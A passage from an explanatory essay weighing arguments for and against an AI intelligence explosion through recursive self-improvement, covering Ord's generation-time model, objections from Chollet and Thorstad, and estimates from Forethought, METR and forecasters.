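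Some rounds of AI improvement are much shorter than others. According to Ord, a system might redesign a scaffold in seconds, but improving pretraining methods takes months and improving chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest rounds change only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same.

If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, and each one multiplies capability by the same amount, Ord expects progress to speed up while the rounds are getting shorter, then settle at a faster but steady rate of growth, and finally level off near some limit. An outsider watching the early part could easily mistake it for an endless explosion.

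AI could deliver ten years of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve, as Ord notes, so Ord's result doesn't rule out dangerous speed. It does make the requirements for a tenfold acceleration more concrete. If each round takes three months, every new model has to bring as much progress as two and a half years of work used to. If rounds take six weeks, each has to bring a little over a year's worth. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so its rounds may already be short, although those projects could have overlapped.

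Ord recommends that governments consider requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. These times would be easier to measure than *λ* or *β*. Ord also warns that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion by measuring returns over a limited period, because the returns could change later.

Companies can also learn from each other. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models several developers whose improvements spread between them, and finds that the industry as a whole can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does. A measurement at one company could therefore understate the feedback across the industry. Secrecy, such as Anthropic's redactions in METR's report, would weaken this industry-wide feedback.

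### The case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, argued in his 2017 essay "The implausibility of intelligence explosion" that people owe most of their abilities to tools, education and knowledge built up by others, so a slightly better brain could not design a much better one by itself. He also pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. Yet in his view science has progressed at a roughly steady rate, even though the number of scientists and the money spent on them have grown exponentially.

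Chollet's argument depends on *r* being low in the growth model, and on how much researchers need from the outside world. Whether *r* is low is hard to test for science as a whole because nobody agrees on how to measure scientific progress. Ord points out that even in chess the answer depends on the scale, because programs have improved roughly steadily in rating points but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chollet's point about surroundings is weaker for an AI system inside an AI company, which can use the same tools and records as the researchers there. It still applies to experiments, because they need chips and a better model doesn't increase the number available.

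The philosopher David Thorstad argues in "Against the singularity hypothesis" that explosive growth is an extraordinary claim and that its supporters have offered far too little evidence for it. He expects harder problems, bottlenecks and physical limits to slow growth. Bloom and colleagues (2020) provide a standard example of ideas getting harder to find. They estimated that keeping up the usual pace of improvement in computer chips took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

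This example is less damaging to the case for an explosion than it sounds. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times over that period, while research effort doubled about four times. Ideas got much harder to find, but each doubling of effort still produced about five doublings in transistor count, which makes *r* about 5. If chips had been able to do all the research themselves, and had needed no new factories, progress would have accelerated. Thorstad's bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection than diminishing returns alone, and the strength of that objection depends mainly on how well AI researchers can make up for scarce experiments.

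Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, expects what he calls "lossy self-improvement", in which models help to build their successors but friction uses up part of the gain in each round. According to METR's note, Lambert reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. He is therefore in effect predicting that *F* will stay below 1. The data so far are compatible with that prediction, but it would still allow a fivefold acceleration if *F* reached 0.8.

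METR's data from Anthropic might have helped test these arguments. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Because of the redactions, readers can't tell whether METR found good evidence that returns are high or just no sign that they are low.

### The case for a rapid speed-up

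Forethought's researchers accept that improvements get harder to find, but argue that AI could increase research effort fast enough to compensate. Eth and Davidson's range for *r*, from 1 to 4, lies at or above the threshold. They also consider improvements that make training faster, which would shorten the rounds, although Ord thinks training times would eventually reach a minimum.

Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress might speed up once AI can fully automate AI research. They gave about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. Their estimates depend on *r*, on how much effort AI adds at the start, and on how far software can improve. So even these advocates of a rapid speed-up consider a tenfold acceleration lasting a year fairly unlikely. For it to happen by the end of 2028, AI would also have to automate the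 research in time.

Other evidence for a rapid speed-up comes from the work AI can already do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This suggests that AI is getting better at some kinds of research judgement, although choosing the next step in a project is easier than choosing the project.

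OpenAI also reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that the company finds the models useful. But the increase could also lower the estimate of *r*. If AI has added a lot of research effort and efficiency has not improved correspondingly faster, each unit of effort now produces less improvement than before.

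Forecasters were cautious before most of this evidence appeared. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines training computation with more efficient methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. People with a strong record in forecasting competitions gave 8%.

Better data on efficiency would narrow the disagreement more than any other single measurement. In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest growth. AI companies could estimate this rate from their own records of how much computing power successive models need to reach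 the same score.
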